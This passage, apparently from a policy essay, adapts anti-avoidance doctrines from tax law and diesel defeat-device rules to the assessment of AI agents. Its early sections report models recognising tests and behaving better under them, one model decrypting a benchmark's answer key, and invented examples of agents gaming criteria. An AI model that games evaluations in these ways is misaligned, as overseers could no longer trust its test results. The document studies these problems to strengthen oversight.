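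A model might not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. This assumes that the models answered honestly. Other evaluators count how often a model mentions, unprompted, in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has done this for several OpenAI models. Its results appear in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic also looks for signs of this awareness inside the model.

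| Model | What the evaluator counted | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Written reasoning recognises an alignment test | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | Written reasoning recognises a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning recognises a test | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs connect test awareness to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs connect test awareness to a choice | 43% |

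The OpenAI and Anthropic figures measure different things, so they don't show which company's models are more aware of being tested. Within each company, newer models recognise tests more often. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test recognition in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within a few months.

A model that never mentions a test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined internally distinguished tests from deployment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic also said that the model did not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

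Some assessors have already had to discount results. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, including a blackmail scenario, because the model so often recognised them as tests. The company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, according to its system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, partly for the same reason.

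Publishing a benchmark can make it easier to recognise. In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking while answering questions from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The benchmark's answers are encrypted, but the code for decrypting them is public. Rogero reports that the model found and decoded the answers in two runs, and tried and failed in 16 others. The model inferred from the questions that it was probably taking a test, then searched for that test. It had no stored description of the test to match, as Volkswagen's software did.

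One proposed remedy is to remove descriptions of specific tests and monitoring methods from the data that developers use to train models. Cam (2026) argues for this in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, but says the argument rests heavily on intuition and needs experiments. Removing the descriptions would give AI assessors something like Dan-Cohen's acoustic separation, because developers could read the criteria but models could not. The separation would fail for an agent that can search the web during the test.

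### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test matters much less if the model would have behaved the same way without recognising it. Across all of Apollo Research's test environments combined, GPT-5 was less deceptive in samples where it showed more awareness of being tested. But some environments produced both more awareness and less deception than others, and within individual environments there was no consistent connection between the two. Apollo therefore stopped treating the overall pattern as clear evidence that recognising the test made the model more honest.

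A better method is to keep the task the same and change only whether the model believes it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, it would be the closest parallel so far to a car that limits its emissions only during official tests.

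Models can also behave worse in tests than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. Giving it the wrong purpose shifted its performance in the opposite direction from giving it the right one. For example, a model that misidentifies a safety test as a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would otherwise follow.

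An assessor therefore can't correct for awareness by marking every result down. It needs to compare test results with real use, as the regulators did for cars. OpenAI does this by replaying past coding tasks. It keeps the earlier conversation fixed and lets a new model continue from there, while another model simulates the responses from tools. Astra showed signs of awareness in 9.6 per cent of these replays, far less than in Apollo's tests. The figure was 0.76 per cent for the original work, which was done by a mixture of models, so the simulation still differs from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of real use alongside such simulations and fixed tests.

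Serious failures are rare in ordinary work, so these comparisons need a lot of data and some tolerance for chance. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 replayed tasks as serious. If that is the true average, other samples of the same size would usually contain about 23 to 45. To avoid failing a later version because of chance alone, an assessor could allow it up to about 1.3 times that rate, much like Europe's conformity factor.

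### Gaps that nobody intended

Volkswagen's employees wrote code to recognise the test, and investigators could find and read it. An AI developer could do the equivalent by sending evaluators' requests to a more cautious model than its customers get. The car rules would apply there almost unchanged. An assessor could require developers to list anything that makes an agent behave differently for different users or in different settings, and treat an undisclosed item as a violation in itself.

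But a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Training rewards whatever scores well, and the resulting behaviour is spread across the model's internal calculations, so a developer has no separate component to disclose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that verbalised evaluation awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training, as Li and colleagues note. A ban on *intentionally* defeating a test would not cover this, and if the assessor had to prove intent, a developer would be safer not checking whether its model behaves differently in tests.

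EPA's definition is the better one to follow because it is based on effect. A similar rule for AI agents could require that an agent's rate of unsafe actions in ordinary use not exceed its rate in the test by more than a stated tolerance. An agent that exceeded this limit would lose the benefit of its test result, whatever the cause. Assessors who can work with a model's internals could also look for the cause. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers changed safety-related behaviour by strengthening or suppressing a model's internal signals of test awareness. Suppressing those signals is roughly like testing a car with its test-recognition software switched off.

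Intent could still affect the penalty. German courts had required many diesel owners to prove deliberate wrongdoing, but in June 2023 the Federal Court of Justice allowed them smaller damages where the carmaker had only been negligent. An assessor could similarly require a developer with an unexpected gap to fix and retest its agent, and fine only developers that knew or should have known of the gap and advertised the test result anyway.

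## Writing an anti-avoidance clause from the American tax doctrines

The American ban on defeat devices worked because it let the EPA consider more than a car's laboratory result. An assessor can apply a similar standard to a whole set of criteria, so that nobody gains by meeting the wording of one while defeating its purpose. Lawyers call this an anti-avoidance clause, and many countries have one in their tax statutes, known as a general anti-avoidance rule, or GAAR. In the United States, judges developed the equivalent case by case, and their disagreements show what a drafter has to settle.

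### The company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had handed her the shares, she would have owed dividend tax, which was higher than the tax on a capital gain. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* gives the dates of the first steps she took instead.

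1. On 18 September, a new company called Averill Corporation came into being.
2. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory.
3. On 24 September, Averill dissolved and gave Gregory the Monitor shares, which were all it owned.
4. Gregory immediately sold them and reported a capital gain.

The tax statute let shareholders receive shares in a new company tax-free as part of a "reorganization". It defined a reorganization to include any transfer of a company's assets to a second company that the first company or its shareholders controlled immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had transferred an asset to Averill, and United Mortgage's only shareholder controlled Averill, so the plan fitted the definition word for word.

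The tax commissioner disregarded Averill and taxed Gregory as if United Mortgage had paid her a dividend in Monitor shares. The appeals court agreed with the commissioner in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), and so did the Supreme Court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935).

Justice Sutherland, writing for the court, accepted that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by lawful means, and did not hold Gregory's motive against her. He asked whether what she had done "was the thing which the statute intended". Congress had meant to help companies rearrange their businesses. Averill never had a business and nobody intended it to have one, so Gregory had not reorganised anything.

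### Four doctrines and their questions

Later courts turned this reasoning into several overlapping doctrines. Under the **sham transaction** doctrine, courts ask whether the reported transaction was real. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), for example, a taxpayer claimed deductions for interest on loans. The Supreme Court called the loans a façade because they had not changed the taxpayer's economic position.

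Courts applying the **business purpose** doctrine ask whether the taxpayer had a reason for the transaction other than saving tax. Gregory had no other reason for creating Averill.

Under the **step transaction** doctrine, a court judges a series of connected steps as a whole. Jonathan Choi's *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* (2020) gives the example of people who put assets into a company in return for its shares. They owe no tax if they control the company afterwards. But if they had already planned to sell the shares, a court will usually treat the exchange and the sale as one transaction and find that they never had control.

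Under the **economic substance** doctrine, courts ask whether a transaction changed the taxpayer's position apart from its effect on tax. Taxpayers sometimes pass this test. In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), a company bought a building, leased it back to the seller and deducted the building's depreciation. The Supreme Court allowed the deduction because the deal had economic substance.

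### The 2010 statute and its penalty

Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code in 2010. When the doctrine is "relevant" to a transaction, the transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax; and
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

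A "transaction" can be a series of transactions, so a taxpayer can't escape by dividing a plan into steps.

The word "relevant" matters because Congress sometimes wants people to do things purely for the tax benefit. Choi points to renewable energy credits, which attract investors who have no interest in renewable energy. These investors would fail the purpose part of the test, but denying them the credit would defeat the point of offering it. The statute doesn't specify when the doctrine is relevant. It requires courts to decide as if section 7701(o) had never been enacted, although no earlier court had used the word "relevant" for this question.

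A taxpayer who fails the test owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty of 20 per cent of it, or 40 per cent if the tax return did not disclose the relevant facts. Liability for the penalty is strict, so good faith and a lawyer's favourable opinion are no defence. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) advises companies to consider this penalty when deciding what to disclose.

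The lower penalty rate is a weaker incentive to disclose than it looks. Suppose a scheme saves 10 million dollars in tax and would fail the test if examined. If disclosure guarantees an examination, a company that discloses will pay 12 million in tax and penalties. A company that stays silent will pay 14 million if caught and nothing otherwise, so disclosure is cheaper on average only if the chance of being caught is above 86 per cent. If the chance were 50 per cent, the penalty for silence would have to exceed 140 per cent of the tax to make disclosure cheaper.

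### Liberty Global and the word "relevant"

The main recent dispute about the statute involves Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent. In 2018 its advisers found a mismatch in a new tax law. An American company owed tax on certain earnings of a foreign subsidiary only if it owned the subsidiary on the last day of the tax year, but earnings that escaped this tax could still support a large deduction when the company sold the subsidiary.

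Liberty Global used the mismatch in a plan called Project Soy, which took four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on the books of a Belgian subsidiary without bringing in any money from outside. In one step, a company further down the group changed its legal form, which tax law treated as a profitable exchange of assets between that company and its owner, with the profit going to the owner. In the fourth step, an affiliate sold the group's stake in the Belgian subsidiary to the British parent before the year ended. Liberty Global treated its $2.4 billion gain from the sale as a dividend, deducted all of it and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

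The US Treasury had tried to close the gap with a regulation in 2019, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had not invited public comment first. The government then relied on section 7701(o). Liberty Global conceded that the first three steps failed both parts of the test. It argued only that the doctrine wasn't relevant, because Liberty Global had followed the tax code exactly and used ordinary steps such as choosing a company's legal form.

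The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this by two votes to one in April 2026. The majority in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend. It judged Project Soy as a whole, warning that taxpayers would otherwise protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps. Federal Tax Procedure's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) agrees with the majority and calls the steps farcical.

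Judge Eid, dissenting, objected that the trial court had reasoned circularly by holding that the doctrine "applies when a transaction lacks economic substance". This made the word "relevant" redundant. Eid would apply the doctrine only where the tax provision depends on economic reality or motive, as provisions using words like "loss", "interest" and "owner" do. On this view, *Gregory* was a case about the meaning of "reorganization", and courts have no general power to override a provision whose terms a taxpayer has met.

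Eid also cited *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a taxpayer deduct losses from a sale intended to produce them, even though the sale barely changed the taxpayer's economic position. The losses were real, and the taxpayer had only chosen when to report them.

On 17 August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three of its twelve judges dissenting. Eid noted that in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) the US Tax Court had required a separate decision on relevance. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the appeals court's April decision gives no test for relevance, so taxpayers remain uncertain.

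Eid's approach would make verdicts easier to predict, but it would also give a planner reason to build a scheme from provisions that depend only on form. The majority's approach prevents this but makes the outcome depend on a purpose that judges have to reconstruct. An assessor is better placed than either group of judges because it can publish each criterion's purpose when it adopts the criterion.

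### Objections to the doctrines

Taxpayers have long complained that they can't predict how courts will apply these doctrines. Two Supreme Court cases, from 1945 and 1950, show why. In both *Court Holding* and *Cumberland*, a company distributed property to its shareholders, who sold it to an outsider, and the government argued that the company had really made the sale. The government won only in *Court Holding*, because the company there had already negotiated the sale itself.

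Strict liability makes this uncertainty more costly. According to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*, the American Forest & Paper Association argues that companies relying in good faith on the tax code could face penalties without fair notice of the standard.

Textualists, who think judges should follow a statute's words, object that courts have no authority to deny a benefit that the words grant. A similar objection applies to agencies. The US Treasury once adopted a regulation that tried to codify the judges' doctrines for partnerships. Jellum argues in *Dodging the Taxman* that the regulation was unconstitutional. An assessor can avoid much of this objection by putting the clause in its published criteria from the start, so that developers agree to it when they submit an agent.

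Choi instead criticizes the doctrines for becoming multi-factor tests that ignore the statute they are supposed to protect. A judge who applies the two-part test literally will deny renewable energy credits, so a judge who wants a sensible result will bend the test or drop it. Choi therefore proposes treating each doctrine as a rebuttable presumption about what a statute means. A court would first ask whether the facts suggest abuse, and then whether the statute's text or purpose shows that Congress wanted to allow the result anyway.

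Kristin Hickman, reviewing the article for Jotwell, doubts that textualist judges are as open to such presumptions as Choi suggests. Some judges use them only when nothing else settles a statute's meaning. An assessor can also avoid that dispute by stating in the clause that the presumption applies first.

However, a statement of purpose won't settle every case. *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law* (Choi, 2022) argues that a statute's purpose can't separate tax shelters from ordinary planning, because some widely accepted plans also get benefits that go beyond the purpose. Suppose an assessor requires human approval for any agent that runs for more than an hour, so that somebody stays aware of long tasks, and a developer makes its agent stop after 59 minutes and start again. Many designs will fall between an agent that carries on exactly where it left off, which defeats the purpose, and one that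 starts afresh and reports to its user each time, which may serve the purpose better than the rule does.

For such cases, Choi would have agencies make policy judgments in advance guidance and courts apply established doctrines to past transactions. Similarly, an assessor could publish a ruling on restarting agents for future tests, but judge finished tests only by the clause and the examples it had already published.

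### What predicts the outcome in court

In *Corporate Shams*, Blank and Staudt (2012) tested the complaint that courts are unpredictable. They read 919 tax cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 1909 and 2011 and found 137 in which the government accused a company of abusing the tax law. The government won 89 of these, or 65 per cent.

They then recorded which of five warning signs the government mentioned in its written arguments and used a statistical model to estimate how each affected the government's chance of winning.

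| Warning sign | Cases | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Outside parties took part | 65 | Hurt the government when alleged without multiple steps |
| Multiple steps | 50 | Hurt the government when alleged without outside parties |
| Inconsistent or irregular accounts | 39 | Government won 80 per cent |
| No business purpose | 34 | No significant effect |
| The company had claimed a refund | 19 | Government won 77 per cent |

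The result for business purpose is surprising, because lawyers and scholars have paid it so much attention. Blank and Staudt acknowledge that the government may not have taken cases to the Supreme Court when the company had a strong business reason, which could explain the result.

They also conclude that having both outside parties and multiple steps helps the government, adding 50 percentage points to its chance of winning. But this figure is added to the separate effects of the two signs, which are about minus 35 points each. The government won 60 per cent of the cases with both signs, slightly below its average, so the combination seems mainly to offset a disadvantage.

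The model fits past decisions fairly well. The government won 87 per cent of the cases in which its predicted chance of winning was above 75 per cent, and one of the six in which it was below 25 per cent. However, Blank and Staudt built the model from these same cases, and 93 of the 137 date from before 1950. The government was also more likely to win when defence spending was high, which has nothing to do with whether a company abused the law.

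The most useful finding for an assessor concerns companies that give inconsistent accounts, such as reporting a large profit to investors and a small one to the tax authority. A developer might similarly tell customers that its agent works without supervision but tell the assessor that a person reviews every action. Comparing the two statements requires much less judgment than deciding what the developer intended.

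### How much planning to allow

Sutherland started from the taxpayer's right to reduce taxes and looked for its limit. David Weisbach, the tax scholar who objected to leaving rare cases out of rules, argues instead that taxpayers have no separate right to plan that an anti-avoidance doctrine must respect. He thinks lawmakers should choose the doctrine whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks, and that taxpayers have a right only to the planning that doctrine doesn't cover.

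Suppose, with invented figures, that widening a clause would catch four more gamed submissions a year, each as harmful as losing 50 hours of work, but would also make 30 honest developers spend 5 hours each checking whether the clause affects them. The assessor should widen the clause, because doing so would prevent harm equal to 200 lost hours and take 150 hours of checking. If widening it again would catch only one more submission and take another 150 hours, the assessor should stop. The developer behind that submission would then keep its pass because catching it would take too much of other developers' time, not because it had a right to exploit the gap.

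This lets the assessor answer developers who claim a right to any result the wording allows. But it also rules out a clause that catches all gaming, because the checking would burden honest developers more than the remaining gaming would harm everyone else.

### From transactions to agents

An assessor can turn most of the doctrines into questions about an agent's run or a developer's submission.

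| Doctrine | Agent's run | Developer's submission |
|---|---|---|
| Sham transaction | Did the reported action really happen? | Does the described safeguard really operate? |
| Step transaction | What did the actions achieve together? | Do several small updates add up to a change that needs a new test? |
| Economic substance | What did the action do for the task, apart from helping the agent pass? | Did the change make the agent safer outside the test? |
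| Business purpose | No obvious counterpart | Would the developer have done this if there were no test? |

In Anthropic's sample test, a customer-service agent must verify the customer's identity and refund no more than 100. An agent that writes "identity verified" without checking anything has reported a sham. An agent that asks for the customer's date of birth but never compares it with the records has taken a real step that lacks substance. An agent that sends three refunds of 100 has kept each one within the limit while refunding 300 in total.

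The business purpose doctrine works for developers because companies have commercial reasons for what they do and usually leave records of them. Liberty Global, for example, called the gap it was using a "mismatch" in its documents. But a model in a test has no business purpose apart from the task, and if its training rewarded high scores, everything it does may be aimed at scoring well, including its honest work. Its written reasoning is also an unreliable record of its motives, as AISI's tests showed. The assessor can instead ask whether the step would have been of any use to the principal if nobody had been scoring the run. This is close to the economic substance question, and the assessor can answer it from the model's actions and their results.

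### A model clause

A clause based on these doctrines, with Choi's presumption added, could read:

> A run or submission that meets a criterion's wording earns no credit for doing so if, taken as a whole, it defeats the criterion's published purpose. The assessor will presume that it does if the pass depends on something that did not happen as reported, or on steps that, apart from producing the pass, contributed nothing to the task or to safety. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the criterion's text or published purpose allows the result.

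The phrase "taken as a whole" covers the three refunds and rules out Liberty Global's argument about its ordinary steps. The clause doesn't mention intent, so an assessor can apply it without determining a model's intent.

The last sentence deals with the problem that Congress addressed only with the word "relevant". Suppose a criterion requires the agent to log each payment in a fixed format. The agent keeps its credit even if the log entry does nothing for the customer, because the criterion's text requires the entry. Or suppose an assessor offers lighter testing to developers that publish their transcripts. A developer that publishes only to get the lighter testing is still doing what the assessor hoped for, just as an investor who buys into a wind farm for the tax credit is doing what Congress hoped for.

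The clause only takes away the credit for a pass. An assessor that also wants a penalty could follow the American model and reduce it when the developer has disclosed the doubtful steps. The reduction can be small for an agent's actions in a test, because the assessor has the transcripts and will probably find the steps anyway. The assessor is much less likely to discover choices made inside the company, such as which failed tests to leave out. To get developers to disclose those choices, it would need a far heavier penalty for failing to disclose than the American one, or a promise that a developer who discloses such a choice loses only the credit.

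## Limiting the clause so that honest developers can rely on the rules

An anti-avoidance clause creates problems for honest developers as well as for those who game the criteria. A developer can meet every published criterion and still lose its pass because the assessor decides, after the test, that the agent's design defeats the purpose of one of them. For example, a developer whose agent stops after 59 minutes and reports to its user at each restart may sincerely believe that this design serves the purpose of the one-hour limit, but can't be sure from the clause alone. British, Canadian and Australian tax law all contain such clauses, and each country limits them differently.

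### The legal demand for fair notice

Lon Fuller argued that laws must be public, clear and prospective, meaning that they apply only to what people do after the laws are made. An assessor can easily publish an anti-avoidance clause, but making it clear and prospective is harder because it exists to catch tricks that nobody has described yet. When an assessor applies the clause to a new trick, the developer learns that the trick was forbidden only after using it.

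Fuller, though, thought a law that only seems precise could do more damage than one that is openly vague, and that lawmakers could often borrow standards of judgment from ordinary life. Developers of AI agents have had little time to agree on such standards, so an assessor will have to supply more examples than a commercial court would.

In the United States, courts can invalidate a vague law under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for certain contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the locality. It was unclear which of several rates was the current one, or how far the locality extended. The court held that a law is void if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Later decisions added that a vague law lets officials choose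 whom to punish.

Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing ordinance for shops selling items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that companies can read the law before they act and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. It also allowed more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal ones. By this reasoning, an assessor can defend a looser clause if it answers developers' questions in advance.

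A change of policy can also deprive people of notice. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the broadcasting regulator had condemned programmes for brief swearing or nudity that its policy tolerated when they aired. The Supreme Court set the findings aside without deciding whether the new policy was constitutional. An assessor would face the same objection if it decided today that restarting an agent evades the one-hour limit and withdrew last year's passes as a result.

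### Britain's double reasonableness test

Britain calls its GAAR a general anti-*abuse* rule. Under the *Finance Act 2013*, a court first asks whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. A lot of ordinary tax planning meets that test. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, can cancel the advantage only if the arrangement is also abusive, meaning that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

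Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The court asks whether anybody could reasonably consider the arrangement reasonable, even if the court itself does not. HMRC's guidance, which Pinsent Masons quotes, describes this as a high threshold. Suppose ten experienced advisers examine a scheme, and seven call it unreasonable while three defend it with sensible arguments. The taxpayer would probably lose under an ordinary test of reasonableness, but keeps the advantage under the British test unless HMRC shows that the three defenders are unreasonable as well as outnumbered.

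A court applying the test considers whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Deductions far larger than the taxpayer's economic loss may suggest abuse, but only if it is reasonable to assume that this result was not anticipated when the provisions became law. Following an established practice that HMRC had accepted at the time may suggest that there was no abuse.

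The Act's procedure also protects taxpayers. HMRC has to prove that the arrangement is abusive and that its proposed correction is "just and reasonable". Courts must take into account the guidance that an independent panel had approved when the taxpayer acted, so a taxpayer can point to what HMRC was saying at the time. This guidance contains dozens of worked examples, and HMRC's *Part D* explains that they include arrangements the GAAR might not catch.

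Since 2016, a taxpayer who loses has also owed a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax advantage. A taxpayer who gives up the advantage before HMRC refers the case to the panel avoids the penalty.

Some lawyers thought these protections were too weak. Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012) pointed out that an earlier proposal had covered only highly artificial schemes, and argued that a filter based on reasonableness would make normal planning considerably more uncertain. Phillips and Stewart (2013), in *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance*, wrote that the guidance gave little help to taxpayers whose affairs didn't closely match one of its examples. Assessors' examples will have the same weakness, especially if they cover only flagrant gaming and plainly innocent conduct.

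### What the advisory panel has decided

HMRC must normally refer a case to the GAAR Advisory Panel before it can finally cancel the advantage. The panel currently has six members, who are appointed by HMRC's commissioners but independent of HMRC. Three of them consider each case and give an opinion on whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action. The opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account, including in cases where HMRC has formally applied it to other taxpayers with equivalent schemes.

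The GAAR Advisory Panel sided with HMRC in its first twenty published opinions before siding with a taxpayer, according to Stein's *First GAAR Advisory Panel Decision in Taxpayer's Favour* (2022). At least eight more opinions for HMRC followed between October 2024 and August 2026. They include two on pension schemes, three described in Ross Martin's *GAAR opinion* (2025), two reported in Ross Martin's *SME Tax Update 30 July 2026* (2026), and the latest, HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026). The panel has therefore sided with HMRC at least 28 times and, it appears, with a taxpayer only once. HMRC publishes opinions only if it can make them anonymous, so there may be others.

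This record doesn't show that the panel is biased towards HMRC, since HMRC chooses which cases to refer and has a strong incentive to pick blatant ones. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) examined 19 opinions, at least 80 per cent of which concerned contrived employment schemes, and suggested that a broader range would be more useful to taxpayers and their advisers.

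Critics have also worried about the opposite bias, towards the tax industry. Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) objected that all six original members were tax professionals and none came from civil society. The panel's opinions so far show little sign of protecting the industry, but the cases were easy, so they are a poor test of this too.

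In each of the panel's three opinions from 2025, somebody put cash and property into a family company in return for shares, then gave the shares to a trust for the company's employees. Such gifts are exempt from inheritance tax. But the company had no employees outside the family, and the trust's ban on benefits for relatives of large shareholders ended when the shareholder died. The panel accepted that setting up a company and an employee trust could each be reasonable, but thought that together the steps looked contrived to avoid the limits on the exemption.

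An assessor can learn more from the case the taxpayer won. A British company that lends money to one of its owners can owe tax if the loan is still outstanding nine months after the company's financial year ends. Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs UK taxpayer in anti-abuse dispute for first time* describes a company that had lent its majority shareholder £10.8 million. The shareholder repaid the loans shortly before the tax fell due, using new loans from the company's subsidiary.

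The panel agreed with HMRC that the arrangement defeated the policy of the law and exploited a shortcoming in it. But the steps were not abnormal, the subsidiary charged a commercial rate of interest, and the new loan could itself become taxable. It also called the failure to cover loans within a group "a big and obvious matter" and did not think the GAAR could fill such a gap.

An assessor should be similarly reluctant to use its clause to repair a criterion that leaves out something obvious. Suppose a rule limits which hosts an agent may contact but doesn't mention other agents it can instruct. If the agent openly delegates the work to them, the assessor should amend the rule instead of accusing the developer of gaming it. Unlike a tax authority, the assessor can't accept the loss until the new rule takes effect, because the agent may be dangerous. The assessor therefore needs a separate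 power to refuse or suspend approval on safety grounds, without finding that the developer did anything wrong.

### Canada's test of purpose and Australia's test of alternatives

Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) since 1988. A court asks whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer arranged the transaction to get it, and whether the result abuses the tax provisions. To prove abuse, the government has to show what the provisions were for and that the transaction frustrates that purpose, and the taxpayer wins if the abuse is unclear.

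The Supreme Court of Canada applied these steps in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023). A struggling drug company had about 90 million Canadian dollars of unused losses and other deductions. The law would have prevented the company from using the losses in a new business if someone had acquired legal control of it. An investment firm instead took only 35 per cent of the votes, with a contract that gave it much of a controlling owner's influence. The company then raised 100 million dollars from the public, started investing in corporate debt and deducted the old losses from its new income.

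Seven of the eight judges held that this was abusive. They thought that Parliament wanted to stop new owners from using a company's losses for an unrelated business, and that the contract achieved much the same result as buying control. Justice Côté, dissenting, said that Parliament had deliberately chosen a precise test, legal control, and that companies should be able to rely on it. Assessors will face this disagreement whenever a developer avoids a bright-line rule. They can reduce it by stating, when they publish a threshold, whether the threshold is itself the limit or only evidence of something broader.

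Parliament strengthened the Canadian GAAR in 2024. The clause now covers transactions where obtaining a tax benefit is one of the main purposes, not just the primary one, and a significant lack of economic substance now counts towards a finding of abuse. Parliament also added a penalty of 25 per cent of the tax benefit, which a taxpayer can avoid by disclosing the transaction or by showing that they reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical one. These exceptions make the penalty more lenient for honest taxpayers than the American strict-liability penalty for transactions without economic substance, while still letting the government collect the tax.

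Australian law depends more on a comparison with what the taxpayer would otherwise have done. Its general clause, Part IVA of the Income Tax Assessment Act 1936, lets the tax commissioner cancel a tax benefit if obtaining it was the dominant purpose of a scheme. A related tax on multinational companies, which took effect in 2017, requires only that the benefit was a principal purpose. Both apply only if the scheme produced a benefit compared with what might reasonably have happened without it.

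PepsiCo won a case on this point in August 2025. Schweppes Australia bottled Pepsi's drinks under an agreement that let it use PepsiCo's trademarks. It paid a company in the PepsiCo group for concentrate, and the agreement set no separate fee for the trademarks. The commissioner argued that part of the price was a royalty, on which PepsiCo owed tax, or alternatively that PepsiCo owed the tax on multinationals. In *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo* (2025), the High Court rejected both arguments by four votes to three. The majority found that Schweppes had paid for concentrate, and that the commissioner had not identified a reasonable alternative to the deal the companies had made.

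| Country | Tax purpose required | What makes the advantage improper | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | One of the main purposes | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable | HMRC |
| Canada, since 2024 | One of the main purposes | The transaction frustrates the purpose of the tax provisions | The government |
| Australia, general clause | Sole or dominant purpose | The scheme reduced tax compared with a reasonable alternative | The taxpayer must disprove it |

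The Australian comparison could help a developer with an unusual design. Suppose its agent stops every hour because its cloud service ends every session after an hour. The developer would have built it that way even without a criterion about long tasks, so the assessor has little reason to suspect gaming. However, the four-to-three vote suggests how much people can disagree about what a reasonable alternative would have been.

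British double reasonableness gives developers more protection than either of the other tests, but it also permits conduct that most experts would condemn. That protection may be too generous when an assessor is only deciding whether to count a run, because a developer that wrongly loses credit can usually repeat the run. The test makes more sense for fines and public findings of gaming, which can ruin a small company. An assessor could therefore apply the ordinary clause when withholding credit and the double reasonableness test when imposing a penalty.

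### Safe harbours

A safe harbour gives developers certainty about one kind of conduct, because an assessor describes the conduct and guarantees that it will count as compliant. HMRC's past acceptance of a practice is not such a guarantee. Under the statute, it is only something that might suggest an arrangement is not abusive.

Safe harbours are rules, so people can game them too. American tax credits for wind and solar power have often depended on when a project began construction. From 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepted that construction had begun once a developer had incurred 5 per cent of the project's cost. The developer of a 200-million-dollar wind farm could therefore secure an expiring credit by buying 10 million dollars' worth of transformers and other equipment. In August 2025 the IRS withdrew this safe harbour for wind farms and for all but small solar projects.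 Developers of the affected projects now generally have to start physical work. The change took effect in September 2025, so projects that had already used the safe harbour kept its protection.

A safe harbour guarantees developers nothing if the assessor can override it with its anti-avoidance clause. But if the assessor can't override it, developers can exploit any gap in the safe harbour until the assessor withdraws the safe harbour. The assessor should therefore offer one only for conduct that would do little harm even if somebody met the conditions in bad faith.

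A safe harbour for agents that submit forms on websites might require the user to see the complete form and its destination before approving each submission. Requiring the agent only to "ask for confirmation" would be too weak, because the agent could ask a vague question or get one approval for a hundred forms. The safe harbour should also exclude forms that could seriously affect somebody else, such as a police tip, because the user's approval does not protect the person accused.

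### Advance rulings

A developer whose design fits no safe harbour may want an answer about that specific design. Tax authorities give such answers through advance rulings, which HMRC calls clearances. The Finance Act 2013 created no clearance procedure for the GAAR itself, but HMRC gives clearances on other tax questions.

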